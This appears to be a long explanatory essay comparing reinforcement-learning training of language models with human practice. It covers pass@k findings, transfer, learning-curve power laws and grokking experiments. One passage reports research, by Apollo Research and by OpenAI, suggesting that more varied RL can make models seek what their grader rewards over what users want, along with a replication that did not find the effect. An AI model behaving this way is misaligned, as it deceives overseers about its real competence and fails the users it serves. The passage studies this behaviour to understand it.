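If RL is practice, does it teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before? To find out, researchers often use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An invented example shows why k matters. Before RL, a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B.

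| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 40% |
| Average pass@10 | 42% | 50% |
| Average pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

RL made the model nearly seven times as good on a single attempt, but it halved what the model could do in 100 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and image problems. The RL-trained models did better when k was small, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark with a model of 32 billion weights, the original led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment, they ran RL on 2,000 problems with eight attempts at each. Success on a single attempt at the training problems rose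 from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set, the original model and the RL-trained model had each solved 25 such problems. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of its 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses matter even less because an answer has to pass a series of tests.

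Yue and colleagues concluded that RL, as developers currently ran it, made models more likely to find solutions already within their reach and gave them no fundamentally new ones. Some of their evidence is weaker than the main result. For instance, they tested only two problems to show that the original model would have been quite likely to write the RL-trained model's solutions. The problems the RL-trained model could solve were also only "nearly a subset" of those the original could solve, so it solved some that the original could not.

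The mathematics of RL helps to explain the narrowing. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how one update changes the probability of a particular solution. Leaving out the random terms, it is

change in probability = η × current probability × f

where η is the size of the training step and f combines the effects of all the scored attempts on this solution. Biologists use equations of the same form to describe how successful types spread through a population. A solution that is already common gains more from each update than a rare one that works equally well. Rare solutions also tend to be missing from the sample. A method that the model uses 20% of the time has an 83% chance of turning up among eight attempts, while one that it uses 1% of the time has an 8% chance. If the common method works, update after update can favor it before the rare one has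 been tried even once.

For people, though, becoming more reliable is a large part of what we mean by practice. A pianist who gets through a difficult passage once in 50 tries can't really play it yet. If she practices until she gets through it nine times in ten, we say she has learned it, even though she could sometimes play it before. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. What a model "can" solve therefore depends on how many attempts we choose to allow, whether 128 or 1,024. The pass@1 column is the relevant one for someone who needs one correct answer and can't check it.

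But human practice can also produce new methods, as it did for the student who learned to remember 79 digits. So it matters whether the limit that Yue and colleagues found applies to RL in general or only to the runs they examined. They left open whether much more RL would overcome it.

Two studies from later in 2025 suggest that the ceiling does not always apply. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider variety of tasks, and took steps to keep its answers from becoming too uniform. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original model failed however many attempts it had. In the DELTA study, Sun and colleagues built families of programming problems that a model could not solve even in many attempts. On such problems, a plain pass-or-fail reward provides no learning signal for RL, as when all eight solutions fail. Sun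 and colleagues therefore gave partial credit first, so that better failed attempts earned more than worse ones. After a long period with almost no success, the model learned to solve some of these families nearly every time.

This looks much like a teacher breaking a piece into parts that a student can manage. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, is even closer to teaching. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RL, raised pass@k well above the original model's at every k they tried. They attribute this to the student model learning new patterns of reasoning from its teacher.

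The question remains unsettled in 2026. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites two more studies from this year which found that RL improved pass@1 but reduced pass@k for larger k. It also reports that a growing number of researchers are changing the training objective to encourage more exploration. Some of them reward the model for a whole set of attempts instead of for each one separately. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is a direct reply to Yue and colleagues. A curriculum here is a planned order of training problems, usually from easier to harder.

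Ordinary RL seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable, though it also seems able to add new ones when training is set up so that the model earns some reward along the way. "The model practiced" could describe either outcome.

### What carries over

Sutskever's prediction was about transfer to other kinds of work, which pass@k on similar problems doesn't measure. The DELTA study tested transfer and found that new skills carried over to variations within a family of problems and to some combinations of skills the model had learned separately. They carried over poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution. That fits the prediction, at least for small, artificial programming tasks.

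Narrow practice also transfers poorly in people. Ericsson and colleagues note that experts remember typical material from their own field far better than novices do, but have no such advantage when the material is rearranged at random or comes from outside their field. Experts who react quickly in their own field do no better on general tests of reaction time. Poor transfer after narrow practice is therefore not yet a sign that models learn differently from people.

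The AI researcher Andrew Ng makes a stronger claim in the letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*: people generalize more widely than models do, and from less training. He writes that developers who want a model to use a web browser may have to build many simulated environments where it can "repeatedly practice a narrow set of tasks," whereas a typical person can do a far wider range of tasks with far less training. He suggests that people may learn continuously from feedback or process images better, and that other mechanisms nobody understands yet are probably involved.

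If narrow training is the problem, more varied training might help. There is some evidence for this in people. In a 1978 experiment by Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth, eight-year-olds threw beanbags at a target. Children who had practiced at two feet and four feet did better at three feet than those who had practiced only at three feet. The usual explanation is that varied practice teaches the general relation between force and distance. Later experiments have not always found the benefit.

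*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports a similar effect in models. The researchers fine-tuned models on worked solutions that were either diverse or similar to one another, then gave both groups the same RL. The models fine-tuned on diverse solutions did better on every measure across a large collection of reasoning tasks, at both model sizes. The variety was in the solutions the models saw before RL, which are more like the worked examples in a student's textbook than the exercises she does herself.

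Variety in RL itself may have a less welcome effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in a model during RL. It predicts that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. The children with the beanbags benefited from this effect, because the same relation between force and distance applied to all their throws. But each of a language model's training environments also contains a grader, so a strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it could succeed in all of them.

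*Physics of RL* explores this possibility in a simplified mathematical model, where enough variety in the training tasks can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end, even if it starts out very rare. It is less clear whether this happens in real models. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test in which they teach a model that its grader likes one thing and another authority, such as its users, likes another, then see which one it tries to please. They found that more RL made a model favor the grader's preference more. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, but did not find the effect. This was a small project with a different model, so it limits how far the original finding extends but does not overturn it.

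A language model's scores could rise across many different tasks because it had become better at the tasks, or because it had become better at getting high scores from the grader. This matters for the analogy to human practice because when a person's practice on one task helps with others, we tend to assume that the skill transferred.

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." His example was a model that keeps fixing one bug by bringing back another. Models have become much better at real work since then, and the example no longer describes current models well. But the improvement doesn't settle his claim, because a model that generalized badly would still get better at real work if its training covered more of that work, and he also said that companies have whole teams producing new RL environments. To tell better generalization from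 broader training, researchers would have to give a model and a group of people the same small amount of experience with a kind of work new to both, and compare how much each improves.

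## Do people and models have the same learning curves, and would it matter?

Psychologists long held that human skill improves along a power law, and a language model's loss falls along one too. This is the most precise parallel anyone has drawn between practice and training, because there is a formula for each side. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom made the case that people speed up at a task as a power of the number of times they have done it:

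time per attempt = a × n^(−c) + limit

Here n is the number of attempts so far, the limit is the fastest time the person could ever reach, and researchers choose a and c to fit the data. If c is 0.5, for example, she needs four times as many attempts to halve the gap between her time and the limit.

Researchers call the matching formula for a language model a scaling law. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write it as

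loss = k × x^(−α) + E

where x can be the number of training steps, the amount of training text or the size of the model. E is the loss that remains however large x becomes, since nobody can predict every next word of a text.

The formulas have the same form, but their axes differ. Newell and Rosenbloom's curve shows how many seconds one kind of task takes. A model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text, averaged over an enormous variety of text. Only the curve for training steps follows a single model as it learns. Wang and colleagues trained 60 separate models for the curve over model size, so it is more like comparing 60 people than tracking one person's practice.

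### How averaging changes a curve

Much of the evidence that human practice follows a power law came from averages over many people. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort examined the individual records, 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. They compared the power law with an exponential curve, in which the gap between a person's performance and its limit shrinks by the same share at every attempt. Under a power law, that share gets smaller as practice goes on.

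*On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that an exponential fit more than 80% of individual cases better than a power law, but that averaging produced a bias toward the power law. The article's own data on forgetting showed the same pattern. The power law's typical error was 31% larger than the exponential's for individuals, but the two were almost equally good when one curve had to fit everybody.

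An example with two imaginary students shows why. After t hours of study, the fast student still gets a fraction e^(−t) of the questions wrong, and the slow student gets a fraction e^(−0.1t) wrong.

| Hours | Fast student | Slow student | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 30 | almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Every hour, the fast student eliminates 63% of her remaining errors and the slow student about 10% of his. Their average number of errors falls by 36% in the first hour but by only about 10% in the eleventh. Both students are still improving at the same rates, but the fast student has almost no errors left, so the average now depends almost entirely on the slow one.

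With many students of different speeds, the average can become an exact power law. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, proved this for learning rates that follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves. In the simplest case, a rate μ occurs with density e^(−μ), and averaging over all the students gives

average error = ∫ e^(−μ) × e^(−μt) dμ = 1 / (1 + t)

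with the integral running from zero to infinity. Other gamma distributions give (1 + bt)^(−a), where a and b describe how the rates are spread. Uniform and half-normal distributions of rates can also produce averages that approach a power law as t grows. The average keeps its exponential shape only if everyone learns at exactly the same rate. In simulations with 20 trials, a power law usually fitted the average better than an exponential as soon as there were more than a few learners.

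Testing people one at a time doesn't entirely solve the problem. Murre and Chessa point out that the same mathematics applies to the items a single person is learning. A student might learn each French word along an exponential curve, but some words are harder than others, so her score on the whole list can still follow a power law. A language model's loss is an average of this kind over millions of different tokens.

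### Plateaus and steps in people

The exponential curve may also be too simple. In both it and the power law, improvement is fastest at the start. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, added an initial delay to the exponential, so that people could improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This delayed exponential fit best in a clear majority of the kinds of task they examined.

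Some learners also improve in steps. In 1899, William Bryan and Noble Harter described plateaus in people learning telegraphic code, when their speed stopped rising for a while. Bryan and Harter thought the learners were reorganizing the skill, moving from letters to words and then to phrases. In 2004, Randy Gallistel and colleagues found abrupt rises in individual animals' records from several conditioning experiments, and argued that the smooth curves in textbooks came from averaging across animals.

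The largest of these studies, *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015), used records from Lumosity, a company that offers online brain-training games. It analyzed 25,280 learning curves, each covering one person's first 500 plays of one of four games. The average curve for each game followed a power law almost perfectly. But according to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, a single smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of the players, depending on the game. The rest were best described by two or more curves joined end to end, as if they had started learning afresh partway through.

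At 78% of these joins, the player's score dropped at first. In more than 80% of cases, the new curve overtook the old one within 50 games. Donner and Hardy suggest that the players had switched to a strategy that was worse at first and better later, much as a two-finger typist slows down when learning to touch-type. That is plausible, but they observed only scores, not strategies. The players were also unusually persistent, because the data excluded anyone who stopped before 500 games.

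The old power law is still a good approximation. After subtracting measurement noise, Donner and Hardy found that a single power law explained 86% of the variation in scores, compared with 91% for the joined curves. Within each piece of the joined curves, power laws fitted slightly better than exponentials, contrary to what Heathcote's team would have predicted. Psychologists have not replaced the power law with another universal curve, so there is no single human learning curve for models to share.

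### Abrupt gains under a smooth loss

Language models have their own version of the averaging problem. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt gains. They supposed that predicting text requires a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta, and that a model has either learned a given one or not. Some are useful all the time and others hardly ever. Suppose the k-th most useful comes up with a probability proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and the model learns the most useful ones first. Once it has learned n of them, its remaining loss depends on how often it needs one of the others:

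remaining loss ∝ sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all k > n ∝ n^(−α)

The total follows a power law even though every gain is a jump.

To show that this could happen, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks at once. Each task was to say whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones added up to an odd number. Some tasks came up much more often than others. The loss on each task stayed level and then fell, at different times for different tasks, and the average loss across all tasks declined smoothly.

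Michaud and colleagues also looked at individual tokens in Pythia, a family of real language models. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They could explain this by saying that most tokens depend on several quanta, but a theory that can explain both sudden and gradual improvement is hard to refute. They admitted that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth, and said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything comes in discrete pieces.

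Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea on a much larger scale, in more than 110 training runs. In one, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and followed its loss on individual tokens of held-out text. Typically the loss on a token stayed high, fell over a limited stretch of training and leveled off. The falls had similar shapes but came at very different times, with many early and fewer and fewer later. They then replaced every token's fall with the same average one, keeping only the differences in timing. From this they could reconstruct how quickly the overall loss declined at each stage, and the same method worked for the curves over data and model size.

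Models trained in runs that differed only in random seed learned the same tokens at about the same time, so the timing was not mainly due to chance. When Wang and colleagues used this timing to give a small model more of the texts whose tokens it was about to learn, its loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

This is good evidence that learning is concentrated in time for each token, but it doesn't establish that models learn in all-or-nothing pieces. Wang and colleagues fitted each token with an S-shaped curve, which can be steep or shallow, and they say they chose it as a simple way to find the main fall in a noisy record. A token also doesn't correspond to a single skill, since predicting one word may take several. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) tries to address this by splitting the loss on each example according to the directions in which the weights move, so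 that several advances on the same example can show up separately.

The quantization model needed other corrections. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it usually underestimates how steeply the loss falls with training steps. Michaud and colleagues had treated the quanta as independent, but Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, argue that what a model learns next depends on what it has already learned. For instance, it may be much easier for a network to learn x⁸ by first learning to square and then applying that three times. In their experiments on artificial tasks, changing only how often each task appeared could reverse the order, so that networks mostly learned the complex tasks before the simpler ones they were built from.

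Smooth averages hide steps in both people and models, but the steps are in different things. The players' steps occurred in one person's score at one game, usually after a setback. A step in Wang and colleagues' data means that one word in one passage became easier to predict. The closest human counterpart is the student with her list of French words, who may learn each word quickly and the whole list slowly without ever changing her method.

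### One learner, two curves

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, takes this further and argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the task. He defines experience as the set of situations in which the learner already knows what to do, and the learning level as the probability that the next situation is one of them. In the simplest version of his model, the learner meets one situation per trial, masters it immediately and never forgets it. If situation k comes up with probability pₖ, the chance that it has not yet come up after t trials is (1 − pₖ)^t. The chance that the next situation is one the learner hasn't mastered is therefore

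error after t trials = sum of pₖ × (1 − pₖ)^t over all k

Suppose first that there are K situations, all equally common. Then each pₖ is 1/K, and the sum becomes (1 − 1/K)^t, which is close to the exponential curve e^(−t/K).

Now suppose that a few situations are very common and a long tail of others are rare, with pₖ proportional to k^(−(1+β)). The frequencies of words in a language roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. After t trials, the learner has probably met most situations with a probability above 1/t and few of the rarer ones. The probability falls to 1/t at about k = t^(1/(1+β)), so the learner has mastered roughly that many. The combined probability of all the rest is proportional to k^(−β), which gives

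error after t trials ∝ t^(−β/(1+β))

This is a power law, and the learner is exactly the same as before. The difference is large even over a modest number of trials:

| Trials | Error with 100 equally common situations | Error with a heavy tail of rare situations (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 7% |
| 300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2% |

With the heavy tail, the learner does well early because the common situations keep coming up, then improves slowly because there is always another rare one to learn. Someone who saw only the two curves could easily think the first learner had kept up her pace and the second had tired or reached the limit of her talent.

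*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) had already derived the same result for a program that stores every example it sees and can answer only when that exact example comes up again. Nobody would say this program practices, understands anything or has insights, yet it can produce a power law, so a power law is not evidence of any of those things.

Novikov concludes that we can't work out a learner's inner structure from its curve. He says power laws can come from a heavy tail of rare situations, from learners who differ in speed, or from errors within a single network that shrink at different rates. He adds that the resulting curves are almost impossible to tell apart in practice. Scoring can also change a curve's shape, since a gradual improvement may look sudden if answers count only as right or wrong.

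His stronger claim, that the shape mainly reflects the task, is less secure. Elsewhere in the same paper, he keeps all the situations equally common and lets the learner's chance of mastering a new one depend on how much it has already mastered. Depending on that relationship, the curve can be exponential, S-shaped or a power law, so here the learner alone determines the shape. We can therefore infer something about the task from the curve only if we already know that the learner is simple, which is what we want to find out.

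Novikov also admits that his model leaves out transfer, interference between skills and generalization, because each situation is either mastered or not. A learner in this model who has mastered 3 + 4 is no better prepared for 4 + 5. Psychologists regard these three processes as decisive for how people acquire skills, and they are also what people most want to know about when they ask whether a language model's training resembles practice.

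### Predicting a model's curve from its text

There is some direct evidence that the task matters a great deal for language models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted how steeply the loss would fall with more data by measuring two properties of the text. One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model gets more of the preceding text, which they describe with an exponent γ. The other is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades as they get farther apart, with an exponent β (unrelated to Novikov's). Faint connections are hard to distinguish from chance in a small amount of text, so more data lets a model make use of words from further back. According to their theory, the exponent of the scaling law should be

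α = γ / (2β)

For a collection of simple children's stories, this gives 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. For Wikipedia articles it gives about 0.141. The predictions agreed well with the curves of models of different designs trained from scratch on each collection. At these values, halving the part of the loss that more data can remove would take about 42 times as much text for the stories and about 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

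This is stronger than showing that two curves have the same shape, because the researchers did not adjust the prediction to fit the scaling curves. But the learner still matters, since Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail for shallow networks, which can't make good use of long stretches of text. Their models were small, and the tests covered connections over only a few tens of tokens. They also mention experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which power laws appeared even though the training data had no obvious power-law structure, so heavy-tailed data can't be the only cause.

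### What a matching curve is worth

In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that each time an aircraft factory doubled the total number of planes it had built, the labor needed for each plane fell by the same fraction. This relationship is also a power law. Novikov remarks that engineers who plan a language model's training are using Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft. A matching curve is therefore no better evidence that models learn as pianists do than that they learn as aircraft factories do.

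A developer who knows how a model's loss falls with data and model size can decide how to divide a budget between them, whether or not the model learns anything like a person does. But as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out, the developer can't tell directly from a lower loss which abilities the model has gained.

Matching curves therefore give the practice analogy very little support. Different curves wouldn't count against it either, since two learners that worked in the same way could have quite different curves if they faced different tasks. Researchers could get better evidence by teaching a person and a model one task, then measuring how much faster each learns a related second task than a comparable learner who skipped the first. Hutter's memorizing program would gain nothing from the first task unless the two tasks shared examples, so a similar pattern of gains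 in people and models would be much harder to dismiss as a coincidence than matching curves are.

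## What is grokking where it is well defined?

Unlike Hutter's memorizing program, some small neural networks eventually generalize beyond the examples they have memorized. Power and colleagues discovered this, and called it grokking, in experiments simple enough for other researchers to repeat, study how the networks work internally, and debate the cause.

### The original experiment

The networks learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the modulus is 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. To add 80 and 50, we subtract 97 from the ordinary sum, 130, and get 33. Division reverses multiplication, so 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100 and 100 − 97 = 3.

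In their best-known run, Power and colleagues used the table for division, which has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries because division by zero is undefined. The network was a small transformer, the type behind most language models, with about 400,000 weights. They trained it on a random half of the entries and withheld the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols were numbers. The network had to fill in the blanks from the pattern of the other entries, as in a Sudoku.

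The network got nearly all of its training entries right in under 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the withheld entries until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. By then, at 512 entries per step, it had gone through its half of the table about 110,000 times. According to Communications of the ACM, the team discovered the effect after accidentally leaving a network to train for much longer than usual.

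The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues also used a table that gives the result of combining any two rearrangements of five objects. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of that table, removing one percentage point made it take 40% to 50% longer to generalize. At that rate, removing five points would make it take five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training entries and on the withheld ones rose more nearly together. For one complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalize in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the formula's table.

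### Two solutions to the same table

A network can get its training entries right by storing each answer separately, which doesn't help with the withheld entries, or by using a general method that works for the whole table. The most common explanation of grokking is that the network learns to store the answers quickly and finds the general method slowly. That alone doesn't explain why a network that already gets every training entry right would change its method.

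Weight decay provides one. It is a penalty on large weights, so that training tries to reduce

total = loss + (α/2) × sum of the squared weights

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, the loss falls a little further if the network gives the correct answer a probability of 99.9% instead of 99%. Networks usually become more confident by making their weights larger, which increases the penalty. A solution that reaches the same confidence with smaller weights therefore has a lower total. On a large enough training set, that is the general method, because storing more entries takes more weight, while a general method costs the same for any number of them.

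The process then goes like this:

1. The network stores the training entries. Its training loss is soon close to zero, but it does no better than guessing on the withheld ones.
2. The general method starts to form, but it is too weak to outweigh the stored answers.
3. Strengthening the general method lowers the total, so training continues to do it. The stored answers become less necessary, and weight decay shrinks them.
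4. The general method becomes strong enough to decide the answers to new questions, and accuracy on the withheld entries rises sharply.

### Reading the method out of the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues identified the general method in one case. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorized these quickly but generalized only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step, so a weight that did nothing useful would lose almost two thirds of its size in 1,000 steps.

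The trained network adds by turning around a circle. Imagine a clock face with the numbers 0 to 112. To add 100 and 50, we turn the hand 100 places and then 50 more. It passes the top and stops at 37, which is the right answer. The network does the same with sines and cosines. For each number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It combines two numbers with a standard trigonometric identity,

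cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for sines. Then it gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

This is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one place short of a full circle. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

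To check that the network works this way, they deleted parts of its calculation. Deleting the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while deleting the other frequencies improved it slightly. This account of the network is the kind of explanation that McDermott's test requires, because it describes what the network does without using the word "grok" or "understand".

Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to study earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a visible jump in performance. They computed the restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the network's output, which shows how well the general method would do alone. They computed the excluded loss by removing those frequencies and testing the network on its training sums, which shows how well it could still do from memory.

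| Epochs | Results on withheld sums | What the progress measures show |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Poor | The network is memorizing and makes no use of the five frequencies. |
| 1,400–9,400 | Still poor | The restricted loss starts to fall and the excluded loss rises, so the network relies more and more on the general method. |
| 9,400–14,000 | Rise to almost perfect | The general method keeps improving, while weight decay clears away the memorized answers. |

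The jump therefore came after about 8,000 epochs of gradual change that the accuracy scores did not show. But the jump would have been hard to predict, because researchers knew the five frequencies only after training ended. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive progress measures this way, from the finished mechanism, and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they could not predict when the jump would happen.

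Irina Rish's team at the Université de Montréal has looked for an early sign that a model will grok. Communications of the ACM reports that in their experiments, the training loss oscillated early in the runs that later grokked. If this holds more widely, researchers could stop unpromising runs early to save computing power.

Measuring too soon can also give the wrong picture of what a network has learned. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) found that when a network's accuracy jumped, its internal representations were three to five times as complex as they ended up, because the network kept simplifying them afterwards.

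### Testing the explanation

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) used the idea of two competing solutions to predict several things that nobody had seen yet. They call each solution a circuit, a mechanism inside the network that produces answers. A circuit is efficient if it can give confident answers with small weights.

In an invented example, memorizing needs one unit of weight for every 20 training entries, and the general method always needs 100 units. Memorizing then needs less weight than the general method with 1,000 entries (50 units) and more with 4,000 (200 units). The two are equal at 2,000 entries, which would be the critical dataset size.

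If this is right, a network that has grokked should lose its ability when it continues training on too few examples, even if it has already seen them all. Varma and colleagues tried this and called the result "ungrokking". Below a certain dataset size, accuracy on the sums left out of training fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, as they had also predicted.

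They expected that near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalize only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did so. This is weaker evidence, because the theory allowed for partial generalization but didn't require it.

The main gap in the theory is that networks can grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues turned it off in their best-known run to show how long generalization could be delayed. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, but think something else in training may favor the general circuit in the same way.

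*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation of the delay. A network gives every possible answer a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Once all its training answers are right, it can lower the loss just by multiplying all the scores by the same number, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that most of each update went into scaling the scores this way, so the network learned little else.

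Eventually, the correct answer's score is so far above the others that the computer rounds the others away. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. The network then gets no training signal from its correct answers and stops improving. When Prieto and colleagues changed the formula for probabilities to avoid this rounding, networks grokked without weight decay, even as their weights grew. When they removed the useless part of each update, the networks generalized without the long delay.

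Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace grokking to the size of the weights, which affects the loss on training data and on new data differently. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data quickly but generalize only after the weights have shrunk. By controlling weight size, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found that networks began to generalize at a consistent weight size, and that weight decay mattered more than the network's design. But weight size can't fully explain grokking either, because the weights grew in Prieto's runs.

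Grokking may have more than one cause. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analyzed a model simple enough to solve mathematically. It sorts examples into two classes using one weak but perfectly reliable clue and hundreds of irrelevant features. The irrelevant features match some of the training answers by chance, so the model can use them to fit its training data quickly. The time needed to learn the reliable clue is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the clue's strength, so a clue half as strong takes about twice as long. This model groks without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents it from reaching the target accuracy.

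Gning and Dohmatob point out that different mechanisms can produce similar curves. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which fits a straight line or flat surface to data. We therefore can't identify the cause of a late rise in accuracy from the rise alone.

### Turning the word into a number

Most of this research compares curves by eye. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, defined the delay, or generalization lag, as a number:

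lag = max(0, validation epoch − training epoch)

The training epoch is the first at which the network gets 99% of its training entries right, and the validation epoch is the first at which it gets 98% of the withheld entries right. The lag is the number of epochs from the first to the second, so if they are epochs 120 and 900, the lag is 780. If the network reaches the validation threshold first, the lag is zero and it has not grokked. Some runs stayed just above 98% for many epochs before catching up with the training accuracy, and Song and Ye chose that threshold so that these runs would not count as grokking.

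They trained transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for a series of prime moduli, with ten seeds for each combination. They count a model size as grokking consistently only if the lag is above zero in all ten runs.

A network does not always grok when it is big enough to memorize its training data. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so memorizing half of the table for 97 would take about 39,000 weights. But networks with far more capacity than they needed often generalized immediately, without memorizing first.

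Song and Ye proposed that the order depends on whether a network memorizes or generalizes faster. To time memorization separately, they trained the same networks on random answers, which have no pattern to find, and compared this with the time the networks took to generalize on actual division problems. Small networks generalized faster than they could memorize random answers. As networks got bigger, both times fell, but memorization sped up more, and grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal. Across the ten primes, this size ranked where grokking began almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.988), but it was typically about 48% higher than the size at which grokking actually began.

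They fitted a formula to each time:

generalizing time = A × pᵃ × P⁻ᵇ

memorizing time = B × e^(γf)

Here p is the prime, P is the number of weights, f is the share of the network's capacity that the training data would fill, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. In very large networks, f is close to zero and the memorizing time can't fall below B, while the generalizing time keeps falling. According to the formulas, memorization is therefore faster than generalization only in a middle range of network sizes. With Song and Ye's fitted values, this range runs from about 240,000 to 5 million weights at p = 113, but only from about 530,000 to 3.9 million at p = 139. It disappears at about p = 168, because larger tables take longer to memorize. Above that, no size of network should grok consistently.

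This prediction was risky because Song and Ye had fitted the formulas only to primes up to 139. When they tested larger primes, no model size they tried had a lag in all ten runs at 193, 197 or 199. They did find five cases of consistent grokking above 168, at 173, 181 and 191, but all five fall within the estimate's uncertainty range of 149 to 193. They were therefore right that consistent grokking would disappear, and roughly right about the prime at which it would stop.

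Nanda and colleagues had seen something similar at a much larger prime, 401, where their network learned the general method immediately at every strength of weight decay they tried. Still, Song and Ye's formulas are based on only ten primes and must be recalibrated for other training settings and tasks.

### Why one run is not enough

Song and Ye had good reason to use ten seeds. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, July 2026) reports experiments on a transformer with only 11,856 weights. Early results suggested that the network could not learn a certain task, that the number of processor threads changed how often it generalized, and that running it on a graphics chip stopped it from generalizing. None of these conclusions held up under further testing. For instance, the network learned the supposedly impossible task almost perfectly when it trained on 40% of the table instead of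 8%.

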